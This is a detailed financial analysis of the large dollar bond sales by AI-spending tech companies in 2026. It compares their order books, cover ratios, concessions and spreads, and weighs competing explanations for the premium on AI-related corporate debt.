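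It is harder to show that surprise itself did damage. Amazon's unannounced sale in July drew unusually weak demand, but it came just after Nvidia and SpaceX had borrowed heavily, so it might have struggled even with a month's notice.

Companies have reasons not to announce bond sales ahead of time. Advance notice can widen the spread before the new bonds are sold, and a fixed timetable may force a company to borrow in a bad week. In August, Alphabet nevertheless told investors through its banks that it planned to sell bonds in the US market twice a year.

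The guidance roughly described what Alphabet was already doing, with one dollar sale in the first quarter and another in August. But it gave buyers of the August bonds some reason to think they wouldn't face another large dollar deal within weeks. It also confirmed that Alphabet would keep borrowing, which should make spreads slightly wider but steadier. The guidance included no amounts and covered only the US market, although Alphabet had raised most of its first-half debt in other currencies.

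## What did the deals from February to August 2026 show?

All seven large dollar bond sales in the table below went through, and at least four raised more than the banks had first suggested. Borrowing became more expensive over the same months.

| Sale | Size | Highest reported orders | Cover ratio | Final spread on longest tranche | Concession | Later trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 9 February | $20 billion | | | 95 (40 years) | | long bonds tighter by late June |
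| Oracle, February | $25 billion | $129 billion | 5.2 | | | long bonds soon wider |
| Amazon, 10 March | $37 billion | $126 billion | 3.4 | 130 (50 years) | | |
| Nvidia, 15 June | $25 billion | $85 billion | 3.4 | | | 20- and 30-year bonds about 8 wider by 26 June |
| SpaceX, 23 June | $25 billion | almost $90 billion | 3.6 | 175 (30 years) | | 30-year bonds up to 28 wider within days |
| Amazon, 7 July | $25 billion | $62 billion | 2.5 | about 125 (40 years) | 12–22 | |
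| Alphabet, 6 August | $25 billion | $115 billion | 4.6 | 130 (40 years) | 10–15 | |

Spreads, concessions and price moves are in basis points. The cover ratio divides the highest reported orders by the amount sold, so the ratios at the close were lower. A blank cell means the figure is unknown, except for SpaceX's concession, which could not be measured because SpaceX was a first-time issuer with no existing bonds. The longest tranches run from 30 to 50 years, and investors usually want a wider spread for a longer loan, so Amazon's 130 basis points in March and Alphabet's 130 in August are not the same price.

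The table leaves out one sale of similar size, Meta's $25 billion in April. Adding it to the six sales up to July gives $182 billion. This total matches Bloomberg's count of the six companies' dollar bonds, which appears in Webull's *Big tech tests bond market capacity* (2026), so no other large dollar sale seems to be missing. The six companies accounted for almost 15% of all US investment-grade issuance in the year to that point.

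### Large orders, then losses in June

Alphabet had expected to raise $15 billion in February but raised $20 billion, after what Bloomberg's *Alphabet Embarks on Global Bond Spree to Fund Record Spending* (2026) calls one of the biggest order books of all time. The Next Web ranks the $115 billion of orders in August behind only Oracle's and Amazon's earlier in the year, so Alphabet's February orders must have been below $115 billion, or less than 5.75 times the amount it raised. Oracle's figure of $129 billion fits this ranking, but it comes from a secondhand summary, AllMind AI's *Amazon’s Massive Bond Sale Draws $126 Billion in Orders*.

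Amazon sold dollar bonds in March, less than two weeks into the war with Iran, and euro bonds the next day. The two sales raised the equivalent of $53.8 billion, which IFR's *Amazon makes market history with largest corporate bond sale ever* (2026) describes as a record for any company. The dollar sale raised $37 billion, more than the $25–30 billion the banks had first told investors to expect, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon Raises $37B From US Bond Sale That Could Hit $50B*.

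Because of that increase, Amazon's cover ratio understates demand. A company with more orders than it needs can offer a lower yield or sell more bonds, and selling more bonds lowers the ratio. The same $126 billion of orders would have covered a deal of $25–30 billion between 4.2 and 5 times, not far from Oracle's 5.2.

Nvidia also borrowed more than it had planned. Its target was $20 billion, as Axios' *AI debt boom ramps up with Nvidia bond sale* (2026) reports, and it raised $25 billion. By 26 June, the spreads on its 20- and 30-year bonds had widened by about 8 basis points, which would have lowered the 30-year bond's price by a little over 1%.

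SpaceX sold $25 billion of bonds eight days after Nvidia's deal. Davis Polk's *SpaceX $25 billion inaugural senior notes offering* calls it the largest first investment-grade sale ever. Treasury & Risk's *SpaceX's $25 Billion Bond Sale Meets Skepticism from Debt Investors* (2026) reports that orders fell from almost $90 billion to $73 billion as the banks cut the spread on offer. That 19% drop is almost exactly the average that Hotchkiss and colleagues found. SpaceX still paid a spread of 140 basis points on its ten-year bonds, about 40 more than the average for BBB debt.

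The bonds then fell fast enough to surprise traders. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that two days after the sale, paper losses relative to Treasuries had reached roughly $305 million. One large dealer was quoting the 30-year bonds at up to 28 basis points above their issue spread of 175. These bonds pay a coupon of 6.65% and have a duration of about 13, so the loss came to

13 × 0.28% = 3.6%

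which is about two years of the spread that buyers were supposed to earn. The widening also undid the whole cut the banks had made to the spread on the longest bonds during the sale. An investor who dropped out on Tuesday because the price had become too tight could have bought on Thursday at roughly the terms first proposed.

Traders suspected that hedge funds and other short-term buyers had ordered the bonds to resell them quickly. If so, some of the $73 billion in orders came from buyers who didn't plan to hold SpaceX debt. Orders had been strongest for the five-year notes and had dropped off most for the 20- and 30-year bonds, so the cover ratio for the whole deal probably overstated demand for those longer bonds, whose prices fell most.

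SpaceX's bond sale was weak evidence of how investors viewed AI debt in general, because S&P expected the company to burn cash through 2030 and its shares had lost more than $600 billion in value in the days before the sale. Spreads on longer bonds from Oracle, which has similar ratings, had also widened soon after their sale, presumably the one in February. But spreads on Alphabet's long bonds from February had narrowed by 26 June, when investors were marking down the riskier borrowers and the newest bonds.

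### Amazon's sale on 7 July

Amazon returned to the bond market without warning four months after its record sale, offering eight tranches. The banks first proposed a spread of about 145 basis points on the longest, a 40-year bond, then cut it to about 125, according to Transport Topics' *Latest Amazon bond demand cools after March debt sale* (2026). CTV News later reported roughly 120 for Amazon's long-dated bonds, a figure that may be rounded or may cover more than one tranche.

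Bank of America judged Amazon's $25 billion bond sale the weakest by any hyperscaler since Meta's $30 billion sale in October 2025. Its analysts put the extra yield on the longest bonds at 18 to 21 basis points, according to Gerut (2026), *Amazon's $25 billion 'surprise' bond sale dangled extra yield*. Bloomberg's range, in Webull, is 12 to 22. The two ranges are consistent if Bloomberg included the shorter bonds, on which the extra yield was probably smaller. On either range, Amazon paid several times BNY's average of 2.95 basis points for the first half of the year. An extra 12 to 22 basis points on the full $25 billion would cost $30 million to $55 million a year.

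Other borrowers' bondholders lost money too. Hyperscaler spreads widened by 6 to 15 basis points that day, and a 15 basis point widening lowers the price of a bond with a duration of 14 by 2.1%. Bank of America also thought the deal had helped push up the ten-year Treasury yield by 8 basis points. Comparing spreads misses that part of the cost, because spreads are measured over the Treasury yield.

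Brij Khurana, a portfolio manager at Wellington Management, told Bloomberg that investors didn't want to buy too many bonds from a company they expected to borrow again within months. People close to the Amazon deal tried to ease that worry by saying it completed the company's dollar funding for 2026 and that any later dollar sale would be opportunistic, which didn't rule one out. Bank of America's analysts still concluded that the deal had added to the uncertainty about supply.

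The weak reception may also have had causes other than fear of supply. Amazon's free cash flow over the latest twelve months had fallen to $1.2 billion from $25.9 billion a year earlier, and some of the same investors had just lost money on SpaceX. Bank of America's analysts themselves didn't consider the pushback very significant. Amazon sold all the bonds it had offered, and the final spread on the longest-dated bond was still 20 basis points below the spread first proposed.

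The weakness lasted through the month. SpaceX's bonds kept falling, Alphabet's larger spending plan set off more selling, and a bond tied to a Meta data center in Texas met lukewarm demand. By early August the mood had improved. Brett Kozlowski, a portfolio manager at GW&K Investment Management, told Bloomberg that investors had reacted well to corporate bonds for a few days, especially those from technology companies, though he thought another large deal would test how strong that demand was.

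### Why one sale has three cover ratios

Published ratios of orders to bonds sold in Amazon's July sale range from 1.4 to 2.5. The 2.5 ratio is based on orders at their peak, and a ratio of 1.6 is based on the orders left at the close.

Amazon lost 34% of its orders between those two counts, ending with about $41 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon launches $25B bond sale to fund AI infrastructure* (2026). At the average rate estimated by Hotchkiss and colleagues, about 0.8% of orders per basis point, it would have lost about 16% after a cut of 20 basis points. GlobalCapital argues that losing many orders can simply mean the starting price was generous, but Amazon's order book was already thin at its peak.

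J.P. Morgan Asset Management's ratio of 1.4 for the first surprise hyperscaler deal of the second half is harder to explain. On $25 billion of bonds, it would mean $35 billion of orders, $6 billion less than the final order book reported in the press. The difference could come from a later count or from averaging the tranches. Suppose a company sells $4 billion of one bond with orders of 1.8 times that amount, and $1 billion of another with orders of exactly 1 times. The whole deal has $8.2 billion of orders for $5 billion of bonds, a ratio of 1.64. A simple average of the two tranches' ratios is 1.4, because the smaller tranche counts as much as the larger one. J.P. Morgan Asset Management doesn't explain its method, so this only shows that both numbers could be correct.

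Apollo, an investment firm that also lends to companies, published the series with the sharpest fall. Its *Cover Ratios for Hyperscaler Bonds Declining* (2026) shows the ratio dropping from nearly 5 in February to below 2 in July. A note under the chart defines the ratio as reported orders divided by the amount issued, for a tranche of a new offering, but doesn't specify whether the orders were counted at their peak or at the close.

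The size of the fall depends heavily on whether orders are counted at their peak or at the end. Oracle's ratio of 5.2 in February used reported orders of $129 billion, which look like a peak figure. If Apollo compared peak orders in February with final orders in July, part of the drop comes from that mismatch. Using peak orders throughout, the ratio roughly halved, from 5.2 for Oracle to 2.5 for Amazon. That is still a large fall, whereas Ma reports that the ratio for investment-grade bonds overall fell by only about half a point over the same months. But when Apollo published on 15 July, Amazon's was the only large dollar deal that month, so the last point on the chart may only reflect weak demand for that deal.

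Bank of America's comparison of cover ratios, 2.5 in July against 3.2 in March, has a related problem. March's highest reported orders give a ratio of 3.4, while 3.2 implies orders of about $118 billion, so the analysts may have compared July's peak with a somewhat later count for March. The fall is clearer in dollars, as orders for Amazon's bonds dropped by about half, from $126 billion in March to $62 billion in July. The cover ratio fell by much less because Amazon was selling $12 billion less in bonds.

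Even the usual benchmark is unclear. Orders for US investment-grade deals in 2026 averaged 4.1 times the deal size in March, according to Bloomberg data cited in Treasury & Risk's *Amazon Issuing Nearly $50 Billion in Bonds* (2026), and about four times in the summer. Bloomberg's reporters compared that average with SpaceX's final orders in June but with Amazon's peak orders in July, so one of the comparisons must be unfair. By either measure, Amazon's July sale was well below average, and Alphabet's peak of 4.6 a month later was slightly above it.

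### Alphabet's sale on 6 August

Two weeks after raising its spending plan, Alphabet offered bonds in as many as ten tranches, with maturities from two to 40 years. On the morning of the sale, the banks had not fixed the size but were aiming for up to $25 billion. They initially proposed a spread of about 155 basis points on the 40-year bond. Starting spreads across the tranches were as much as 40 basis points wider than those on Alphabet's existing debt, according to Advisor Perspectives.

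Orders peaked at about $115 billion, or 4.6 times what Alphabet eventually sold. The banks then cut the spread on the 40-year bond by 25 basis points, to 130. Sina Finance's *谷歌母公司Alphabet发行250亿美元投资级债券，共十种* (2026), a news flash from a Chinese financial site, gives the same starting and final spreads as The Next Web. The two outlets may share a source, so their agreement is only weak confirmation.

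A cut of 25 basis points is the average that Hotchkiss and colleagues found for investment-grade bonds. Amazon's longest tranche in March had also started at 155 basis points and finished at 130, but it ran for 50 years. Alphabet therefore paid the same spread to borrow for 40 years as Amazon had paid for 50.

Alphabet's final order book isn't public. If it lost orders at the average rate of 0.8% per basis point, it finished with about $92 billion, or 3.7 times the bonds sold. If it lost 34%, as Amazon had in July, it finished with about $76 billion, or 3 times the bonds sold. Even the lower estimate is nearly double Amazon's final ratio.

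The bonds' legal terms can be checked more firmly than the order book. Cleary Gottlieb, which represented Alphabet, and the underwriters' law firm, in Davis Polk's *Alphabet $25 billion notes offering*, list the same ten tranches in this SEC-registered offering. They add up to $25 billion:

| Maturity | Amount | Coupon |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | $0.75 billion | floating |
| 2028 | $1.25 billion | 4.500% |
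| 2029 | $0.5 billion | floating |
| 2029 | $2 billion | 4.625% |
| 2031 | $3.5 billion | 4.875% |
| 2033 | $2.5 billion | 5.200% |
| 2036 | $4.5 billion | 5.450% |
| 2046 | $3 billion | 6.250% |
| 2056 | $4.5 billion | 6.375% |
| 2066 | $2.5 billion | 6.500% |

The law firms give coupons but not spreads, so the 130-basis-point spread comes from press reports. It looks plausible, because a new bond's coupon is usually close to its yield, and subtracting 1.30 percentage points from the 6.5% coupon gives a government yield of about 5.2%.

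Alphabet will pay $162.5 million of interest a year on the $2.5 billion of 40-year bonds. About $130 million of that reflects the government yield and $32.5 million the spread. The rise in Treasury yields since February therefore probably added more to Alphabet's interest bill than investors' doubts about AI debt did.

Headlines about Alphabet's deal pair the price of the 40-year bond with the $115 billion of orders for all ten tranches, but that bond makes up only a tenth of the deal. Nobody has published the orders for the 40-year bond alone. At SpaceX, the longest bonds attracted weaker demand than the shortest. If Alphabet's orders followed the same pattern, the deal's overall ratio of orders to bonds sold, 4.6, overstates demand for the 40-year bond.

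Alphabet's orders were 4.6 times the size of its deal, which looks like a strong recovery from Amazon's 2.5 times a month earlier. A better starting price would explain only a small part of the difference. Alphabet's banks started 10 basis points wider than Amazon's had for a bond that also matures in 2066. At the average response to price, that would have raised Amazon's orders by about 8%, to $67 billion.

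Alphabet drew nearly twice the orders Amazon did, although its opening discount relative to its own existing bonds was no larger either. Amazon's final spread of 125 basis points included a concession of 18 to 21, which implies that its comparable existing debt traded at 104 to 107. Its starting spread of 145 basis points was therefore about 40 above that debt, similar to the widest gap in Alphabet's starting prices.

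Over the month, spreads on existing hyperscaler bonds had risen, so the debt may have become attractive enough to bring buyers back. Treasuries had also rallied. Alphabet had raised its budget two weeks before its deal, so investors knew it might borrow. They may also prefer Alphabet to Amazon. One deal from each company isn't enough to show which of these factors mattered.

Alphabet kept its sale to $25 billion despite all those orders. Amazon had also kept to that amount in July, whereas at least four of the five earlier sales had grown. Both companies may have raised all they needed. But a larger deal would have added to the supply of bonds that already worried investors, and Alphabet may have preferred to use the extra orders to lower its borrowing costs.

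### February's 40-year bond and August's

Alphabet's two dollar sales are the most closely comparable pair in the table because each included a 40-year bond maturing in 2066. The February bond priced at a reported 95 basis points over Treasuries and the August bond at 130, a rise of 35.

Analysts told Reuters, in the report carried by CTV News, that Alphabet had paid a concession of roughly 10 to 15 basis points over its existing bonds. Subtracting that from 130 gives the spread at which a comparable old bond was trading just before the sale:

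130 − 15 = 115 basis points

130 − 10 = 120 basis points

Trading in existing bonds had therefore already added 20 to 25 basis points to February's 95, and the concession added the other 10 to 15. On each $1 billion borrowed, the yearly cost breaks down like this:

| | Basis points | Yearly cost per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| February spread | 95 | $9.5 million |
| Wider spread on existing bonds | 20–25 | $2.0–2.5 million |
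| August concession | 10–15 | $1.0–1.5 million |
| August spread | 130 | $13.0 million |

The extra 35 basis points cost Alphabet $3.5 million a year per $1 billion borrowed, or $8.75 million a year on the whole 40-year tranche. It will pay that until 2066 unless it retires the bonds early, even if spreads fall.

The opening prices give a rough check on the split. If the maximum gap of 40 basis points applied to the 40-year bond, the old debt was trading at 155 − 40 = 115, and the final concession was 15. If the maximum applied to another tranche, the old debt was trading above 115 and the concession was smaller. The concession on the 40-year bond was therefore at most about 15 basis points, and trading in the old debt had added at least 20.

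The lower end of the concession is less certain. The analysts' range seems to describe the whole deal, and the concession on the 40-year tranche could have been below it. The comparison bond is also an imperfect match. Government yields had risen since February, so the older bond, with its lower coupon, was presumably trading below face value. Some investors prefer such bonds, which can shift the spread by a few basis points for reasons unrelated to AI.

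The split shows when borrowing costs rose, but it can't fully separate the reasons, because investors may sell old bonds ahead of a new bond sale they expect. Alphabet's new budget gave them two weeks to do so, so the August sale itself may account for some of the 20 to 25 basis points.

Since the spreads on Alphabet's long February bonds had narrowed by late June, the 40-year bond was probably trading below 95 basis points then. If so, the entire rise to 115 or 120 took about six weeks. Hyperscaler spreads widened by 6 to 15 basis points on the day of Amazon's sale alone. JPMorgan's strategists described a somewhat milder episode, in which spreads on some hyperscaler bonds widened by around 15 basis points and then partly recovered. Alphabet's 40-year bond may have moved more than most because of its long maturity, or because the new budget concerned Alphabet in particular.

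The rise therefore did not build steadily with each new deal. Alphabet raised $31.8 billion in other currencies in the first half, Amazon set its record in March, and in late June the spreads on Alphabet's long bonds were still tighter than at issue. Investors seem to have changed their minds quickly, after three sales of $25 billion in just over three weeks and then a larger budget. Spreads that widened in six weeks might narrow just as fast, so comparing February with August isn't enough to establish a trend.

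### What the orders and prices establish together

Investors placed the $115 billion of orders in August when the banks were offering Alphabet's debt at a discount to its market price, so the total doesn't mean that demand had returned to its February level. If the banks had proposed a spread of 95 basis points again, a sensible investor would have ignored the new bond and bought the old one at a spread of 115 basis points or more. As long as each new bond is first offered at a wider spread than the old ones, a company can attract huge orders at every sale while its borrowing costs keep rising.

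Companies also choose when to sell bonds. Alphabet borrowed after the market had improved for several days, and it could have waited if the week had gone badly. SpaceX and Amazon went ahead in worse conditions. The seven deals come from five companies of very different strength, and Alphabet's two sales are the only ones with reported spreads on longest tranches of the same maturity. These data are too limited to estimate how much extra yield investors demand for each additional $10 billion of debt.

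The deals do show that a company can draw strong orders and still pay more to borrow. In August, Alphabet had above-average peak orders but paid 35 basis points more than in February. This fits Reschke's view three weeks later that AI bonds would sell but that their price was uncertain. Amazon's July sale also fits, since every bond sold even though orders were half those in March. JPMorgan helped run Alphabet's August sale and both of Amazon's dollar sales, so Reschke's colleagues had seen all three order books.

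The numbers fit less well with the idea that each new sale tests an unknown price. Most of Alphabet's 35 basis point increase since February was already visible in the trading of its old bonds before the sale began. An investor who took the old bonds' spread of 115 to 120 basis points and added the 12 to 22 that Amazon had just paid would have predicted 127 to 142, and the new bond priced at 130. The sale settled the last 10 to 15 basis points, which is more than the few basis points of an ordinary deal in 2026 but less than half of the total increase.

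The 35 basis points also include any change in what investors charged companies in general. If spreads on long bonds from banks and drugmakers had widened by the same amount, Alphabet's higher cost would have little to do with AI.

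## How large was the premium on AI debt, and why do the figures differ?

Estimates of the premium in the summer of 2026 ranged from 7 to 55 basis points. The highest figure accompanied Reschke's interview, and ПРАЙМ describes it as the gap between the five hyperscalers' bonds and other US companies' debt. In August, Karen Choi, a portfolio manager at Capital Group, put the spread on technology bonds at 89 basis points, nine above the investment-grade market, according to CTV News. The Japanese bank MUFG (2026) had found a gap of seven basis points in mid-July.

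Goldman Sachs's figure for AI-related issuers was around 115 basis points, against 78 for the broader market in ICE BofA's data, according to a Reuters report published by KSL on 22 September, *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt*. *Après-moi, le déluge* (Donahue, Lloyd and Talaga, 2026) compared only bonds rated BBB and found that technology companies paid 21 basis points more than industrial companies.

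| First group | Compared with | Date | Spreads | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers (ПРАЙМ) | other US company debt | 27 August | | about 55 |
| AI-related issuers (KSL) | investment-grade market | September | 115 and 78 | 37 |
| BBB technology (Donahue and colleagues) | BBB industrials | end of June | 110 and 89 | 21 |
| Technology (CTV News) | investment-grade market | August | 89 and 80 | 9 |
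| Technology (MUFG) | investment-grade market | 17 July | 83 and 76 | 7 |

The three figures for the whole market lie between 76 and 80, so the benchmark explains little of the difference between the premiums. Most of the difference comes from which bonds are counted as AI debt.

### What goes into each average

A technology index is a poor stand-in for the hyperscalers. Slok (2026), in *How Diversified Is Your Portfolio, Really?*, puts them at 4.8% of the US investment-grade index, up from 2.7% in July 2025. Technology makes up about 10%, according to Donahue and colleagues, so at least half of the sector's debt belongs to other companies. Some are software firms whose bonds fell because investors feared that AI agents would replace their products, and MUFG lists this fear among the causes of wider technology spreads. These firms' wider spreads raise the technology average but don't measure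 the price of data-center debt.

Among the hyperscalers, Oracle makes the most difference. It had about $96 billion of long-term debt in November 2025, as The Irish Times' *Investor angst over Big Tech’s AI spending spills into bond market* (2025) reports, and has borrowed heavily since. Suppose Oracle accounts for a quarter of the group's debt and pays a spread of 200 basis points, while the other four average 90. The group's average is then

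0.25 × 200 + 0.75 × 90 = 117.5

Against a market at 78, that is a premium of almost 40 basis points. Leave Oracle out and it is 12.

Maturity also affects the premium, since long bonds pay wider spreads. TwentyFour Asset Management's *How hyperscaler issuance is reshaping the Treasury curve* (2026) calculates that 41% of the hyperscalers' bond sales in 2025 and 2026 had maturities beyond 15 years, compared with 16% for the ICE BofA US corporate index.

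To see how much this could matter, imagine a market in which investors treat every company alike. All of them pay 50 basis points on bonds of up to 15 years and 110 on longer ones. With the maturity shares above, the averages are

market: 0.84 × 50 + 0.16 × 110 = 59.6

hyperscalers: 0.59 × 50 + 0.41 × 110 = 74.6

The hyperscalers appear to pay a premium of 15 basis points, even though no investor charges them anything extra.

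The invented spreads are close to real ones. Murugaboopathy reports that in 2026 Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle paid a median spread of 60 basis points on new bonds of five to seven years and 118 on those of more than 20. Maturity could therefore explain all of a nine-point gap, if long bonds make up as large a share of the technology index as they do of the hyperscalers' debt. It can't explain a 55-point gap, which would require a difference of 220 basis points between the spreads on long and short bonds.

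Ratings have the opposite effect, making the premium look smaller when it is measured against the index. The average bond in the index is rated A-, according to MUFG, while four of the five hyperscalers are rated AA- or above and would normally pay less than the average. If AA bonds generally pay 45 basis points and the market pays 78, an AA company paying 90 pays 12 more than the market but 45 more than other AA companies.

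In the KSL report, Russell Brownback, a deputy chief investment officer at BlackRock, described some deals as AA companies pricing closer to BBB levels. Aviva Investors similarly says that Meta's longer bonds trade in line with those of many BBB companies, despite Meta's AA- rating.

By contrast, *Carnage In Hyperscaler Credit*, a November post on Real Investment Advice, an investment adviser's blog, includes a chart in which spreads for every hyperscaler except Oracle were at or below the average for AA bonds since the start of 2025. That would mean no premium. Both accounts could be right, since a five-year Microsoft bond and a 40-year Meta bond are very different loans, and Brownback was talking about new deals, which include a concession. Still, reports of AA companies paying BBB prices would, on their own, give the wrong idea of what the typical hyperscaler bond pays.

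Including the hyperscalers in the comparison group makes very little difference to the premium, because they make up only 4.8% of the index. A gap of 55 basis points over the rest of the market would shrink to about 52 if measured against the whole market. For technology, which makes up 10% of the index, a gap of nine basis points over the whole market would grow to ten if measured against the rest of the market.

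The 55-basis-point premium remains hard to explain. If other companies pay a spread of about 78 basis points, the hyperscalers must pay about 133. That is more than the median spread on their new bonds of over 20 years, and close to the 130 that Alphabet paid in August to borrow for 40 years. The average would be that high only if it included many long bonds, a lot of Oracle debt, or both.

Bloomberg's figure is also hard to reconcile with the technology index. If the hyperscalers made up just under half of that index and paid 133 basis points, the other technology companies would have to pay about 49 for the average to be 89. That is low for a group that includes many BBB borrowers, though the result would change if the index classes some hyperscalers, such as Amazon, under another sector. The most likely explanation is that Bloomberg's figure describes long or recently issued bonds. Goldman's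 37 looks closer for hyperscaler debt as a whole, although it covers a wider set of companies.

### How technology lost its old advantage

Any premium is new, because technology companies used to pay less than the market thanks to their strong balance sheets and low borrowing. Neil Sutherland, head of US fixed income at the asset manager Schroders, told Reuters that the sector had gone from trading "materially through the market", meaning at much narrower spreads, to trading at wider spreads than the market. J.P. Morgan Asset Management also calls this a reversal of a long-held advantage.

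The change began in the fall of 2025. Spreads on Oracle's bonds widened by 48 basis points between 1 September and 14 November, according to Bank of America figures in Fortune (2025). Apollo's *Investment grade credit spreads* (2026) leaves Oracle out and compares only bonds of 7 to 11 years, which removes most of the effect of differing maturities. It shows that by January, spreads had been rising for the other hyperscalers and falling for industrial companies. Apollo plots the two groups on separate scales, so the chart is good evidence of the direction of these changes but not of their size.

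Donahue and colleagues report that BBB technology and BBB industrial bonds both had spreads of about 100 basis points in November 2025. By the end of June, the technology spread had risen to 110 and the industrial spread had fallen to 89. About half of the premium therefore came from the ten-point rise in technology spreads, and the rest arose because investors became keener on industrial bonds.

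### Yardeni's case that spreads barely moved

Ed Yardeni, a veteran Wall Street strategist, argued in a note on 24 August that demand for AI-related bonds had been so strong that their spreads had barely widened (Ma, 2026, *Wall Street used to worry that too much U.S. debt would crowd*). He thought the flood of company debt had raised Treasury yields instead.

Spreads in the broad market support his view. The US investment-grade spread was 74 basis points in mid-September 2025, its narrowest in 15 years, as Janus Henderson reported at the time. A year later, after a record amount of borrowing, it was 78 basis points.

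But a hyperscaler premium would barely move that average. Companies that make up 4.8% of the index and pay 55 basis points more than the rest raise the average by only 2.6 basis points. In an August analysis carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026), the asset manager PIMCO compared the dollar index with and without the five hyperscalers and found that a gap had opened since the start of the year. PIMCO also measured the share of the market whose spreads had widened by more than 30 basis points relative to the index within two months. That share had recently reached its highest level since the tariff shock of April 2025.

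Murugaboopathy's medians for new bonds support Yardeni better, because they cover only hyperscalers and group the bonds by maturity. From 2025 to 2026, the median spread rose from 30 to 40 basis points on the shortest bonds, from 50 to 60 on bonds of five to seven years, and from 108.5 to 118 on bonds of more than 20 years. These increases of about 10 basis points are small after such a surge in supply.

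Analysts quoted by CTV News, by contrast, said that the premium on Amazon's long bonds, roughly 120 basis points in July, would have been about half as large a year earlier. The figures probably differ mostly because they start from different dates. Hyperscalers sold most of their 2025 bonds late in the year, when investors had already begun to ask for higher premiums, so the rise looks smaller when measured from the 2025 median than from the summer of 2025.

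Prices after issue also count against Yardeni's claim. In mid-July, 79% of the bonds that hyperscalers had sold since early 2025 were trading at wider spreads than on their first day, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives. TwentyFour puts the widening in 2026 at around 30 basis points. Yardeni was right about company bonds in general, but his claim was about AI bonds, and the evidence on those is mostly against him. Still, spreads rose less than some headlines implied.

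### What were investors charging for?

MUFG lists ten reasons for the wider spreads, and most of them fall under one of three explanations. Investors may want payment for absorbing so many bonds. They may think the companies are becoming weaker borrowers, or they may doubt that AI spending will earn enough. Doubt about returns is partly a forecast of weaker credit, so the last two overlap. They still lead to somewhat different expectations:

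| Explanation | Maturities | Ratings | Bonds outside AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy supply | long bonds widen most, because hyperscalers sell so many | the heaviest borrowers widen most, whatever their rating | stay tight, unless investors sell them to make room |
| Weaker credit | long bonds widen most at strong companies; short ones suffer too at weak companies | the weakest balance sheets widen most | little change |
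| Doubt about returns | long bonds widen most, because they depend on profits decades away | companies that rely most on AI income widen most | suppliers and data-center owners widen too; others don't |

Comparing maturities does little to distinguish the three explanations, since spreads on long bonds should widen more under all of them. Mostly they did. According to MUFG, spreads on SpaceX's five-year bonds widened by 32 basis points between their sale in June and 17 July, while those on its 30-year bonds widened by 63. An RSMR (2026) outlook had predicted in May that heavy supply would widen the difference between long and short spreads. Yet the hyperscalers' median spreads at issue rose by about the same amount at every maturity, which fits none of the explanations very well.

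Outside AI, spreads stayed near historic lows, and Loren Moran of Wellington Management told Reuters that recent pharmaceutical and insurance deals had needed little or no concession. This rules out a general fear of company debt, but it is consistent with each of the explanations, so it doesn't help decide between them either.

PIMCO used a cleaner test, comparing Amazon's and Alphabet's dollar bonds with their euro bonds. Each company backs its bonds in both currencies, so fear of default should widen the spreads on both about equally. The dollar bonds had done worse. The hyperscalers had added a net $120 billion to the dollar index in 2026 and only €22 billion to the euro index, so PIMCO attributed the difference to supply and to dollar buyers tiring of the debt.

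PIMCO's comparison can explain only the difference between the two currencies, however. If doubts about Amazon had widened spreads on its dollar and euro bonds by 20 basis points each, the comparison would not detect it. Something was affecting both currencies, because Bloomberg found hyperscaler bonds among the worst performers in every market where the companies had sold them. Duquerroy and colleagues attribute the rise in euro spreads partly to uncertainty about future earnings. They add that the premium on the longest euro bonds looks larger than it is, because hyperscalers borrow for longer than other companies.

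Credit default swaps (CDS), which insure lenders against a company's default, offer another way to separate the causes. Most trading is in five-year contracts, which removes the maturity problem. Heavy bond issuance should also affect the price of this insurance less than it affects bond prices.

In April, S&P Global's *Not All Investment‑Grade Tech Credit Trades the Same* (2026) found that Meta's five-year bonds paid up to 37 basis points more than the cost of insuring them against default. That extra compensated buyers for something other than default risk, and supply is an obvious candidate. By September the pattern had shifted, and MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) reports that the cost of insuring most hyperscalers' debt had risen even more than their bond spreads since the previous fall.

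Analysts disagree about what that means. MSCI points to banks, which buy protection to stay within their issuer limits. Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, thinks investors are changing their minds about the hyperscalers' finances. Chief Investment Officer's *How AI Debt Issuance Is Reshaping the Corporate Bond Market* reports his main evidence, that the cost of insuring banks' debt stayed steady even though banks issue more bonds than any other industry. This isn't decisive, because banks have borrowed on that scale for years and their lenders therefore have no sudden need for new insurance.

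The ranking of companies is better evidence for Slok's view. On 17 July, insuring Oracle's debt cost 189 basis points a year, against 76 for an AA- company, evidently Meta, 57 each for Alphabet and Amazon, and 48 for Microsoft. This order follows financial strength. Supply alone can't explain it, because Amazon sold far more bonds than Oracle in 2026 but its debt cost much less to insure. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all have more cash than debt, while Oracle has four times as much debt as cash, according to GlobalCapital's *Bond market could define AI's winners and losers*. S&P had cut Oracle's rating to BBB- on 9 July.

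Oracle also provides the best evidence that investors doubted returns. Later that month, the cost of insuring its debt reached a record 212 basis points as traders considered what cheap Chinese AI models might do to the profits from renting out computing power, according to Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (2026). News about demand for computing would not have moved the price so much if investors cared only about the number of bonds on sale. Aviva Investors similarly attributes the weakness of Meta's bonds to high spending, a business less diversified than its rivals', and less clarity about how Meta will make money from AI.

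The premium probably doesn't have the same cause at all five companies. For Alphabet and Amazon, the main cause is the supply of bonds, and uncertainty about later profits is a smaller one. Oracle has a credit problem that would cost it money even if the others stopped borrowing, and Meta seems to be somewhere in between.

### Safe companies, unattractive bonds

Most of the fund managers Reuters interviewed said they were not worried about default. Brownback called the widening a matter of supply and demand, and Sutherland said that for Amazon and Google it was "not really a credit issue".

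But a company can become a weaker borrower without coming close to default. If its rating falls from AA to A and its spread widens by 30 basis points, a bond with a duration of 14 loses about 4.2% of its price. S&P Global warned in July that investors were growing wary of rising debt at companies they had known for reliable cash flow. Ally Betancourt of J.P. Morgan Private Bank considers such concerns overblown because the borrowers have little debt relative to their size and their earnings are rising.

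In *Artemis's Snowden*, Stephen Snowden (2026), head of fixed income at the fund manager Artemis, preferred the bonds of a software provider and a data-center company to those of Alphabet and Microsoft. A client had suggested to him that Alphabet and Microsoft were great credits whose spreads were too wide, which would make their bonds a bargain.

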